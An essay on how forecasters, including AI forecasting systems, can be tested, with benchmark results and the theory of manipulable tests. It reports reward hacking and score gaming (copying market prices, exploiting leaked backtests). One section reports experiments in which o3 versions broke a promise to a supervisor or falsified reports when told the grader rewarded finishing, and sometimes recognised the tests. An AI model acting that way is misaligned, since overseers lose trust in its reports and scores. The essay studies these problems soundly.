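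### Should a forecaster answer for what never happened?

Dawid's *prequential principle* (from "predictive" and "sequential") holds that an assessment of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. One reason for the principle is that many forecasters have no complete theory to assess. Vovk and Shafer (2005) point out in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* that a forecaster may use any new information or ideas that turn up before the next forecast.

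The principle also ensures that two people with the same record receive the same verdict. The global category test, by contrast, may reject only one of them because of a forecast for weather that never happened, and no data can show whether that forecast would have been right.

On the other hand, someone who buys a theory often wants forecasts for situations that have not arisen. For example, a government may ask what would happen under each of two policies, though it will adopt only one. Hypothetical forecasts can also expose an absurd theory, such as the one behind Bob's rule for the average-forecast test.

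If Alice permits every theory and promises to pass the true one, Bob can manipulate every test that follows the prequential principle, while some tests that break it are non-manipulable. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni say that this "poses a difficulty for the prequential principle", but that the difficulty may disappear if Alice restricts the permitted theories or if Bob's computing power is limited.

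In practice she gives up little by following Dawid's principle, because breaking it helps her only if the test has no deadline, and even then Bob may fail only in very unlikely weather.

### Forecasting as a defence against bets

Vovk and Shafer draw the opposite lesson from the same mathematics. For them, the theorems show how to forecast well. They represent a statistical test as a bettor who tries to get rich at the forecaster's odds. A ticket costs p, the announced chance of rain, and pays 1 if it rains. Each morning the bettor declares how many tickets she would buy at every possible price. If she would buy S(p) tickets at price p, her gain for the day is

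S(p) × (x − p),

where x is 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one. A negative S(p) means that she sells tickets. She starts with 1 unit of money and may never bet more than she can afford to lose. If she nevertheless gets very rich, the forecasts were bad.

The forecaster sees the function S before he announces p. Suppose S is continuous, so that small changes in the price lead to small changes in the stake. He then proceeds as follows:

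1. If she would buy at every price, he announces 1. Her tickets cost 1 and never pay more than that.
2. If she would sell at every price, he announces 0. She then receives nothing for tickets that may cost her money.
3. Otherwise her stake is zero at some price, because a continuous function can't pass from positive to negative without crossing zero. He announces that price.

For example, suppose it has rained on seven of the last ten days and she sets S(p) = 0.7 − p. At a price of 0.4 she would buy 0.3 tickets, and at 0.9 she would sell 0.2. The forecaster announces 0.7, at which she does not bet. Her wealth never rises above 1, because each time the forecaster chooses a price at which she cannot gain, whether it rains or not. This method, called *defensive forecasting*, needs no randomisation and no knowledge of the weather.

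A single bettor can run many tests at once by dividing her money among several strategies, one for each test. Suppose she starts with 1 and gives a thousandth of it to one strategy. If her total never exceeds 1, that strategy can never multiply its share by more than 1,000. Vovk and Shafer warn that this limit becomes too weak to be practical when the bettor combines too many tests.

The third step fails if her stake jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose she bets heavily on rain when the forecast is below 50% and heavily against it otherwise. If it rains exactly on the days with a forecast below 50%, she can double her money every day. The forecaster therefore has to randomise, as he does to fake calibration. Vovk and Shafer prove that she can then get rich only if a second gambler, who bets that the forecaster's random number generator is faulty, gets rich too. They also doubt that such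 jumps matter, because no computer can carry out a rule that switches at an exact real number.

### Where the knowledge comes from

A forecaster can succeed against a bettor with forecasts that are far from the true probabilities. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, and the bettor always sets S(p) equal to the frequency of rain so far minus p. If the forecaster announces that frequency, S(p) is always zero and the bettor never gains anything. The frequency settles near 0.5, but the true chance of rain is 0 or 1 every day, so the forecasts are wrong by about 0.5.

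The forecaster did not prepare for a second bettor. She bets half her money on rain after each dry day and half her money against rain after each wet one. At prices near 0.5, her money grows by a factor of about 1.5 a day, or about 58 in ten days. If he had known her strategy, he would have announced 1 after every dry day and 0 after every wet one, because she will buy in the first case and sell in the second at any price. Those forecasts would have been exactly right, but he would have learned the pattern from her rather than from the weather.

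So the quality of defensive forecasts depends on the tests. If one of the bettors follows the true theory, the forecaster can stop her from getting rich only by moving towards the true probabilities, but someone has to supply that theory. Olszewski and Sandroni make the same point more generally, that forecasts made to pass a test may stay far from the truth and need to share with true forecasts only the properties the test examines.

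The result is good news for a forecaster whose goal is to be calibrated, but not for a tester who wants to know whether Bob has information that she lacks. If Bob may be strategic and the test is manipulable, she knows before the first day that he will almost certainly pass. She could also run his method herself without paying him.

Vovk and Shafer are reluctant to call the numbers predictions, because the method works however the weather turns out. They suggest calling them "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future". They also conclude that saying events follow some unknown probabilities means very little, since a forecaster can produce suitable probabilities for any sequence. A theory stated in full before the data arrive is much more informative, because the data can refute it. This is compatible with the results on falsifiability, which concern what Alice can infer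 about the person who stated the theory.

*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) connects such refutations with merging, in which forecasts converge. Data can refute an honestly reported opinion whether or not the data also bring Bayesian observers to agree, but if people may be strategic, refutation is possible only where the data produce that agreement.

### Being fooled without being harmed

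If Alice only wants to make good decisions, she may not need to know whether a theory is true. In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya consider a decision maker who already has a theory and must decide whether to replace it with a new one that may be fabricated. They show that a test exists that is guaranteed to pass a true theory and passes a false one only when adopting it would do her no substantial harm.

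Suppose the chance of rain is 50% each day, as Alice believes. As in the earlier example, she loses 0.1 if she carries an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 if she gets wet without one. Under Bob's theory, the chance of rain is 90%. His theory is false, but Alice would carry the umbrella under either theory, so she loses nothing by adopting his. If the chance under Bob's theory were 5% and she believed him, she would leave the umbrella at home, and her average daily loss would rise from 0.05 to 0.45. A test of this kind may pass the first theory but has to reject the second.

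Olszewski and Peski get similar protection from a contract that lets Alice dismiss a forecaster whose advice is no longer worth its cost. Echenique and Shmaya get it from the test alone, but they measure harm relative to Alice's original theory. If that theory was poor, a false theory can pass and leave her decisions as bad as before.

Such a test also becomes more complicated to use when many people have to judge the same theory. Echenique and Shmaya study a society whose members all guard against harm in this way but start from different theories. The society collectively rejects most theories, including true ones, under some versions of the test, but accepts true theories and rejects false ones under others.

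## What the records of AI forecasters show so far

Most public tests of AI forecasters compare them with people who have good forecasting records. In the newest comparison, the best AI systems roughly tied with a team of professionals. These systems, often called bots, use large language models to search the news, reason in text and then state a probability.

### Bots against professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus holds regular contests between bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. For example, a team that gave the outcome 60.16% would lead by 0.26 points if the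 other team gave it 60%.

If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time (a p-value of 0.935). But this p-value also implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a true lead of about six points for either team. Earlier gaps were much larger:

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Significant lead for the professionals? |
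| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In spring 2026, Metaculus gave 297 questions to 173 bots and 99 of those questions to professional forecasters, whose forecasts the bots could not see. It chose a team of ten bots by their results on the questions the professionals did not get, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the choice. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. The 95% confidence interval for the bot team's score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bot team's wins were by larger margins.

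Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. Adding more bots to the team does not help, because most are weaker than the top ten. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

Anyone, human or bot, can enter the Metaculus Cup. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won, AFP reported that October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In the spring Cup, humans had come first and second and a bot third. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that a Cup has only about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck.

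De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot led the best human by 661 points to 621 in the summer standings on 20 August. That 40-point lead is weak evidence of greater skill. In the spring team contest, the gap between the teams typically varied by about 18 points from one question to the next. At that rate, luck alone would typically shift the gap over fifty questions by about 130 points.

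### ForecastBench and the AIA Forecaster

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, and half from data series such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, showed no statistically significant difference from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Nor did systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values between 0.14 and 0.16).

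These p-values do not prove that the systems are equally good. The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, while the AI systems answered later questions. The institute therefore has to adjust for how hard the questions were, and it acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The adjustment also makes the published scores hard to compare across dates. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. The score fell because the published index adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions so far, and the newer questions were harder. Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August. The superforecasters' figure is based on only 57 resolved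 market questions.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, had already reported a tie with superforecasters. In their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, ten AI agents research each question separately. A supervising agent looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. A final step multiplies the log odds by √3 to correct the models' habit of staying too close to 50%, which turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. The scores below are Brier scores, so lower is better:

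| Questions | Number | AIA Forecaster | Comparison | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ForecastBench, original set | 498 | 0.1076 | Superforecasters: 0.1110 | 0.15 |
| ForecastBench, updated set | 602 | 0.1099 | Superforecasters: 0.1152 | 0.09 |
| Heavily traded markets | 1,610 | 0.1258 | Market price: 0.1106 | 0.06 |

The system also forecast 64 markets before they closed and scored 0.1002, against 0.1111 for the market price. That sample is too small to show which was more accurate.

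### Training on the score

Developers also train models to forecast by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The questions are about events that happened after the model's original training data ends, but whose outcomes the trainer already knows. If the reward is the negative of the squared error, the trainer is optimising the Brier score that testers will later use.

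*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes a common training method in which the model gives many answers to the same question. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Even if the reward is a proper score, dividing by the standard deviation can mean that honest probabilities no longer earn the highest expected reward.

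Suppose an event has a 60% chance and the model's answers lie close to 60%. A slightly higher answer gains reward in proportion to 0.4 if the event happens, and loses reward in proportion to 0.6 if it doesn't. Without the division, these cancel on average, since 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, and the model stays at 60%. The division makes the gain and the loss equally large. The average is then proportional to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so training keeps pushing the answer up towards 100%. A trainer can avoid this by leaving out the division.

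Levy got the best results by rewarding answers close to the market price, which also keeps the target from depending on luck. After training on 512 Polymarket questions, a small model came closer to market prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a model trained and tested this way learns to predict prices, and the test can't show whether its forecasts contain any information that market prices don't.

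Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that models can earn reward without reasoning well. A simple rule can do well on many ForecastBench questions. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, tested a program that relies mainly on how often a data series rose over similar past periods. Across 16 sets of these questions, the program's average Brier score was 0.1841 (lower is better), almost level with the best system tested, at 0.1839. A simplified imitation of the AIA Forecaster scored 0.2054.

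An AI system may therefore already be tuned to the score before it is tested, much as Bob can tailor his forecasts when he knows Alice's test. With a proper score and new questions, the surest way to improve the expected score is still to forecast better. But flaws in the questions can let a model raise its score without forecasting better, and training will reward it for exploiting them even if nobody intended it to cheat.

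### Answers that leak into the past

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often run backtests. They ask the AI about past events and try to block any information from after the supposed date of the forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, examines how backtests go wrong.

Search engines are one source of leaks. When Alur and colleagues asked for information on the fashion company Tapestry from before 21 July 2024, the search service returned a July 2025 share price from a live display on a web page. They estimate that 1.65% of their search results contained leaked information. Removing every result that their automatic checker flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

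Leaks mattered far more for another model, OpenAI's OSS-120b. They occurred in 17% of its news searches and affected 57% of the questions. Alur and colleagues therefore dismissed its score of 0.1076 on the heavily traded markets, which seemed to beat the market price.

Paleka and colleagues also point out that the choice of questions can give away answers. Suppose a backtest in mid-2025 uses only questions that are already settled, and one of them is whether two companies will merge by the end of 2026. That question can be settled by then only if the companies have merged or something has ruled the merger out. A forecaster who knows how the tester chose the questions should therefore lean heavily towards yes.

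Leaks of answers into backtests usually begin as honest mistakes, but training a model on leaky backtests rewards it for finding the leaks. Asking about events that have not happened yet prevents both accidental leaks and those a model learns to find.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose the true chance is 50% on every question, and Carol says 50% while Bob says 60%. Bob's squared error is 0.09 lower than Carol's when the event happens and 0.11 higher when it doesn't. His error is 0.01 higher on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1.

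For an 80% chance of detecting this gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a tester needs about

(2.8 × 0.1/0.01)² = 784 independent questions,

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. If the true chance is 90% and Bob says 80%, the standard deviation falls to 0.06 and 282 questions are enough. Metaculus had 99 shared questions in its spring comparison. Wang had 1,077, and they still did not settle a difference of 0.003.

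Correlated questions count for less. Alur and colleagues made their 1,610 market questions from 322 markets by asking about each one on five dates. All five questions about a market have the same answer. If the differences in score within a market have a correlation of 0.8, the 1,610 questions carry as much information as

1,610/(1 + 4 × 0.8) = 383 independent ones.

*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published by Good Judgment, which sells these forecasters' predictions, gives them a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better). The superforecasters had been more confident than the market about the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, all of whom won, so one national swing might explain much of their lead. The scores also assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted. A Republican win there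 would raise the superforecasters' own score to 0.108, an increase larger than their lead over Polymarket.

Correlation between outcomes is just a source of statistical error for an honest forecaster, but someone who only wants to come first can exploit it. They could exaggerate every Democrat's chances, which would lose badly if the Republicans have a good night but beat more careful rivals if they don't. With two entries, they could exaggerate the Democrats' chances in one and the Republicans' in the other.

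### Skipped questions and copied prices

A forecaster can improve an average score by answering only the questions that suit them. Two bots in Metaculus's spring contest had averages good enough for the top five, but they had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions and may have been lucky. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score, which encourages answering more of the questions. ForecastBench requires answers to 95% of the questions and enters a forecast of 50% for any left unanswered.

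Totals can also make a forecaster look better than it is. In the spring Cup, a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, which puts it in the top 3%. But *AI Forecasting in 2026* adds that it also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so most of the people it beat had answered fewer.

The easiest way to exploit a forecasting test is to copy the market price. ForecastBench shows forecasters the price from ten days before their answers are due. Dominus calculates that anyone who submits this price unchanged would score about 70.9 on the benchmark's index for market questions, where always answering 50% scores 50. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 score no higher than that. The institute's own baseline models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would do better by copying it.

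Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market price. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. When each is tested alone, Cassi's system beats the price by 0.022 in Brier score and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, though the confidence intervals are wide (0.006 to 0.040 and 0.002 to 0.035). Dominus considers it fair to test these two alone because other people had singled them out beforehand.

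### Short questions and long ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns events that were settled within months. The markets in Alur and colleagues' set all closed between 2 April and 23 May 2025, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that Metaculus's questions were also settled within months. A forecaster can do well over such periods by predicting that most things will stay as they are, but this helps less over ten years. Anyone who takes these results as evidence of skill at long-range forecasting is responsible for that mistake, since the forecaster only answered the questions it was given.

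Success on one kind of question may also not carry over to others. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that a test about a year earlier found them significantly worse at conditional ones. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year, and it did.

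### What a tie with strong humans supports

Metaculus's score for bots against professional forecasters is a form of the likelihood-ratio test for rival forecasters. On yes-or-no questions, the sum of the scores divided by 100 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, if the questions are independent. In spring 2026 the bots averaged −2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions, which gives a logarithm of −1.58. This is a ratio of about 5 to 1 in favor of the professionals, well short of the 20 to 1 used in earlier examples.

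The theorem behind that test assumes that one of the two forecasters knows the true probabilities, and nobody has shown that the professionals do. A tie is therefore evidence only that the bots forecast about as well as skilled people on questions like these. It is hard to tie without real information when the professionals' forecasts are hidden, but a forecaster who can see the rival's numbers, as with market prices on ForecastBench, can tie by copying them.

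A more informative test is whether an AI system improves on a price that everyone can see. On the heavily traded markets, Alur and colleagues found that a mixture of about one third AIA forecast and two thirds market price scored 0.106, better than the 0.111 for the price alone. A forecast that only copied the price could not have produced this improvement. But these were backtests, in which leaked answers can produce the same improvement, and the 64 live markets are too few to rule out a leak.

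## What the theorems imply for a predictor that knows more than its testers

Suppose a company offers Alice an AI system that it claims forecasts better than any human. She has no better forecaster to check its answers against. The theorems describe this situation, but an AI system doesn't meet every assumption of the proofs the way Bob does.

### Which assumptions an AI system meets

*Bob knows the test.* This assumption holds if the developer trained the system on the score that Alice will use, even if the system can't describe that score. If Alice writes a new kind of test after training ends, the assumption holds only in part. No single strategy passes every possible test, but the developer may have trained the system on a similar one.

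*The test is fair to every theory.* This assumption usually applies in full. The more information the system has that Alice lacks, the less reason she has to rule out any of its theories in advance. However, the company may rule some out for her. If it advertises that the system gives the right answer at least 80% of the time on a certain kind of question, she can apply the 70-of-100 test. A system that fails may still give the true probabilities, but it did not perform as advertised.

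*Bob can do unlimited computation.* This assumption applies in part. The general test by Fortnow and Vohra needs more running time than the forecaster has, so Alice can't run it on a laptop against a system in a data centre. Their factoring test takes little computation but doesn't help with ordinary questions. Even a data centre can't pass every long test by brute force, but passing a calibration test doesn't require brute force.

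*Alice sees only the forecasts Bob makes.* This assumption fails, to Alice's benefit, because she can ask frozen copies of the system what they would forecast after histories that never happened. Few human experts would agree to such questioning, and none could forget the previous question. In principle she could now use the global category test, but the theorem still applies to any test with a fixed deadline, which covers most practical uses. Copies are more useful for checking whether the system's answers are consistent with each other.

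*Bob has no informed rival.* Adding a second AI system removes this assumption only if one of the two is informed. Systems trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, in which case the likelihood ratio between them stays near 1. Suppose each system typically misses the true probability by 10 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their forecasts then typically differ by only 6.3 points, compared with 14.1 if the errors were independent. If Alice wrongly assumed independence, she would conclude from the 6.3-point difference that each system typically misses by about 4.5 points instead of 10.

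### Whether training produces a manipulator

The theorems prove that a strategy for passing without knowledge exists. Whether a trained system follows such a strategy is a separate, empirical question.

A language model seems unlikely to follow Foster's rule for faking calibration. The rule offsets old errors, so it requires a record of earlier forecasts and outcomes, which a language model doesn't have if it answers every question in a separate session. Training on the squared error of each answer also penalises following the rule. If the true chance is 40%, announcing 70% to offset earlier errors adds 0.09 to the expected squared error. A developer would create Bob's incentive by rewarding calibration over a batch of answers, or could add a separate program that adjusts the model's forecasts based on its record.

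There is better evidence for a more general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

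| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. The model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training on 14 coding evaluations. Conflicts between users, company leaders and EU law changed its behaviour much less.

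None of these tasks involved forecasting, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also deliberately made the grader reward something other than what the developer wanted. When a forecasting question resolves and the score is proper, the grader rewards what the developer wants, so even a system that aimed only to maximize its score would report its honest probability. This no longer holds when a backtest leaks answers, when a human judge prefers confident prose, or when nobody will ever grade the answer. The experiments don't show that any forecaster exploits these situations, but they are a good reason to test for it.

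There is also reason for caution about questioning copies of the predictor on invented histories, because the copies may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognised a stated grader preference as a test and answered accordingly. To test a system that normally reads the news, testers would have to invent convincing news.

### When outcomes come late or never

Alur and colleagues point out that testers have only a narrow window for evaluating a language model. The model has probably memorised the outcomes of events from before its training data ends, and testers have to wait for the outcomes of later events. For a question about 2045, the wait is too long to help someone who must decide now.

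Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, is an extreme case because it can arrive only once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of its arrival for the research organisation RAND. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. AGI had not arrived when the report was written, so no forecaster had a record of dating it correctly. An earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' or from old predictions that had already failed.

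Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain score by next year, and badly calibrated on long, vague ones. Even on precise questions, small errors can grow over time. If one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance each year and another gives it 4%, their chances of it happening within 20 years are 33% and 56%. To tell the two yearly rates apart with the usual 5% test and an 80% chance of success, Alice would need about 480 independent one-year questions of the same kind, which don't exist for an event that can happen only once.

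More short-term data can't show whether the system's forecast for 2045 is good. Two theories may agree on everything that will happen next year and disagree completely about 2045, and any short-term record is then equally likely under both. To draw conclusions about 2045 from such a record, Alice has to assume something that connects the two, for example that the yearly chance stays constant. If the system's short-term record is excellent, she can reasonably trust its short-term forecasts on similar questions, but how far she should trust its forecast for 2045 depends on how well she can defend that assumption.

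Delay slows Bob down too. Under Foster's rule with ten possible forecasts, he needs about 4,000 questions to bring the part of his error that shrinks with time down to 5 percentage points. If he answers one question a day and learns each outcome a year later, he can run 365 copies of the rule in rotation, so that each copy's last outcome is known before its next turn. But each copy needs its own 4,000 questions, so he needs about 4,000 years, compared with about eleven if there were no delay.

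If Bob sees no outcomes until after his last forecast, he can't use later forecasts to offset earlier errors. Suppose Alice asks 1,000 questions about independent events, and passes a forecaster whose average forecast is less than 5 percentage points from the frequency with which the events happen. An informed expert passes at least 99.8% of the time. When Bob saw each outcome before his next forecast, he could pass this test by keeping a running total of his errors. Without those outcomes, he has to guess the frequency. It could be any of the 11 values 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and his average forecast can be close enough to at most one of them. So however he randomises, there is a frequency at which he passes at most one time in 11.

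This protection depends on the events being independent. If a single coin toss decides all 1,000 of them, an expert who correctly says 50% every time is certain to fail. Alice would need a more lenient test to be fair to that expert. If she wants the test to be fair however the events are connected, the minimax argument applies again and Bob can pass without feedback. Long-range questions about AI are often connected, since one breakthrough could settle hundreds of them.

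### Checking the answers against each other

Alice can look for contradictions without waiting for any outcome. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this for systems whose answers people can't verify in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1, and rewording a question must not change the answer. A forecast of how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year must not fall as the year gets later. Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule.

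*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures contradictions by how much money a trader could make from them. In its example, a system gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. A trader could sell a ticket on each party for 0.60, with each ticket paying 1 if that party wins. The trader would collect 1.20 and pay out at most 1, making a profit of at least 0.20 whoever wins.

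If a system's answers are inconsistent, they can't all be the true probabilities, so Alice can refute the claim that they are before any of the events has happened. Consistency is much weaker evidence for the claim, because it shows only that the forecaster has some theory, which may be wrong. If Bob treats every event as an independent fair coin toss, he gives any two of them a 50% chance each, a 25% chance of both and a 75% chance of at least one. His answers never contradict each other, even though he knows nothing about the events. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

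Bob doesn't even need a theory if the checks are few. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything passes several checks, including those on negation and rewording. This strategy fails a check on conditional probabilities, because the chance of A times the chance of B given A is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the answer for A and B together is 0.5.

That conditional check was also the best guide to accuracy among the models they tested. On questions from forecasting websites, its violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so less consistent models tended to forecast worse. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles. Part of the link arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When the researchers built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions, it became more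 consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar test a set of related forecasts at once. They rely on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a trader can lock in a profit exactly when no probability distribution fits all the forecasts. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a share's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the neighbouring range, and 81.67% for the two combined. The parts add up to only 78.33%. A trader can buy a third of a ticket on each part, sell a third of a ticket on the combination, and make about 0.011 for certain.

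They asked each of 15 models about 14 related events, putting each question in a separate session so the model could not see its other answers. The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, a hundredfold difference, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more consistent models again tended to be more accurate. For the most consistent one, GPT-OSS-120B, adding an irrelevant remark about a phone battery at 70% increased the contradictions, while asking all 14 questions together almost eliminated them. The last result may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple consistency measures, which compare the outcomes listed for a single event. Alice should therefore put each question to a fresh copy of the model.

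The method also works for distant events. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a share's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, and found three to four times as much inconsistency as for the next day. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028.

A predictor's consistency is the best guide to its accuracy when nobody has trained it to be consistent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes earlier work in which reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes also reduced contradictions, although the developers had not aimed at that. He proposes penalising contradictions directly in training. That could make the forecasts more useful, but consistency would then be another test known in advance, and Alice would learn less about a predictor's accuracy from seeing it pass.

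### Scoring against other forecasts

Another substitute is to score today's forecast against a later one. If next year's forecasters will know more and report honest probabilities, the best forecast today is the average of what they will say, which is also today's true probability. If they are ignorant, the same score rewards predicting their opinions. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median expert date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. Someone who predicted that change would have scored very well, whichever date turns out to be closer.

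Scoring a system against its own later forecasts is worse, because a system that never changes its forecasts gets a perfect score. Alice can still check whether forecasts change too much. If a forecast starts at 30% and is always the true probability, the squares of all its later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. If a forecast moves between 30% and 60% eight times, the squares of those changes already add up to 8 × 0.09 = 0.72. One such case could be bad luck, but an average that high over many questions would show that the system is not reporting true probabilities.

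Scoring a system by its agreement with other systems has the same weakness as using rivals to check it. Systems that make the same errors score well because they agree, and a more accurate system loses points for disagreeing with them.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A system with many users may change the events it forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes. Suppose a candidate's vote share is 66% minus a tenth of the share a pollster publishes, because some supporters of a clear favourite stay at home. If the pollster publishes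 60%, the candidate gets 60%.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can find such predictions efficiently and stay calibrated, even within many subgroups, without knowing how people will react. But it also proves that these forecasts can pass every test that compares them with the outcomes and still explain none of the variation in the outcomes.

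Suppose, as an extreme example, that the chance of a bank run always equals the chance that the system announces, because depositors act on the announcement. Every forecast is then perfectly calibrated. Announcing 50% gives an expected Brier score of 0.25, while announcing 0% or 100% gives a perfect score of 0. Training a system on that score therefore rewards announcing 100%, which ruins the bank, as much as announcing 0%. The system's perfect record would come from its influence over depositors, so testers could not use it to judge what the system knows about banks.

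AGI forecasts can have this kind of influence too. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring AGI closer. They compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip makers adopted it as a plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Alice can avoid the problem in a test by keeping the forecasts sealed until the outcomes are known. The record then shows how well the system predicts events it doesn't influence, which may differ from how well its published forecasts will do.

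### When usefulness is enough

For many purposes, Alice only needs to know whether the system improves her decisions. She can find out by comparing how well she does with it to how well she would do without it, as in the contracts that pay a forecaster for beating a default.

Suppose she runs a shop and has to place 400 similar orders. The system gives a forecast for each one, and she bases a random half of the orders on the forecasts and places the rest in her usual way. If the profit per order has a standard deviation of $100, the difference in average profit between the two halves has a standard error of $10, so an average gain of $30 per order would be strong evidence that the system helps. Bob can't fake this by randomising, because he can raise her profits only by giving her useful forecasts. As with contracts that pay only for useful forecasts, the impossibility theorem doesn't apply.

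This covers a large share of the forecasts people want, including those of demand, delays, equipment failures and the weather. It requires many similar decisions with results that Alice can see fairly soon. She should repeat the comparison when the developer changes the model or she starts using it for a different kind of decision.

A government deciding how to prepare for AGI can't run such a comparison. Sarma and colleagues recommend that it rely less on the predicted date. It can invest in things useful in many scenarios, such as the ability to evaluate AI systems, and decide in advance which developments should make it reconsider, for example AI automating more than half of AI research. Planners who do this have less to lose if a forecaster turns out to be ignorant. They still need rough probabilities, because money spent on one scenario is not available for another.
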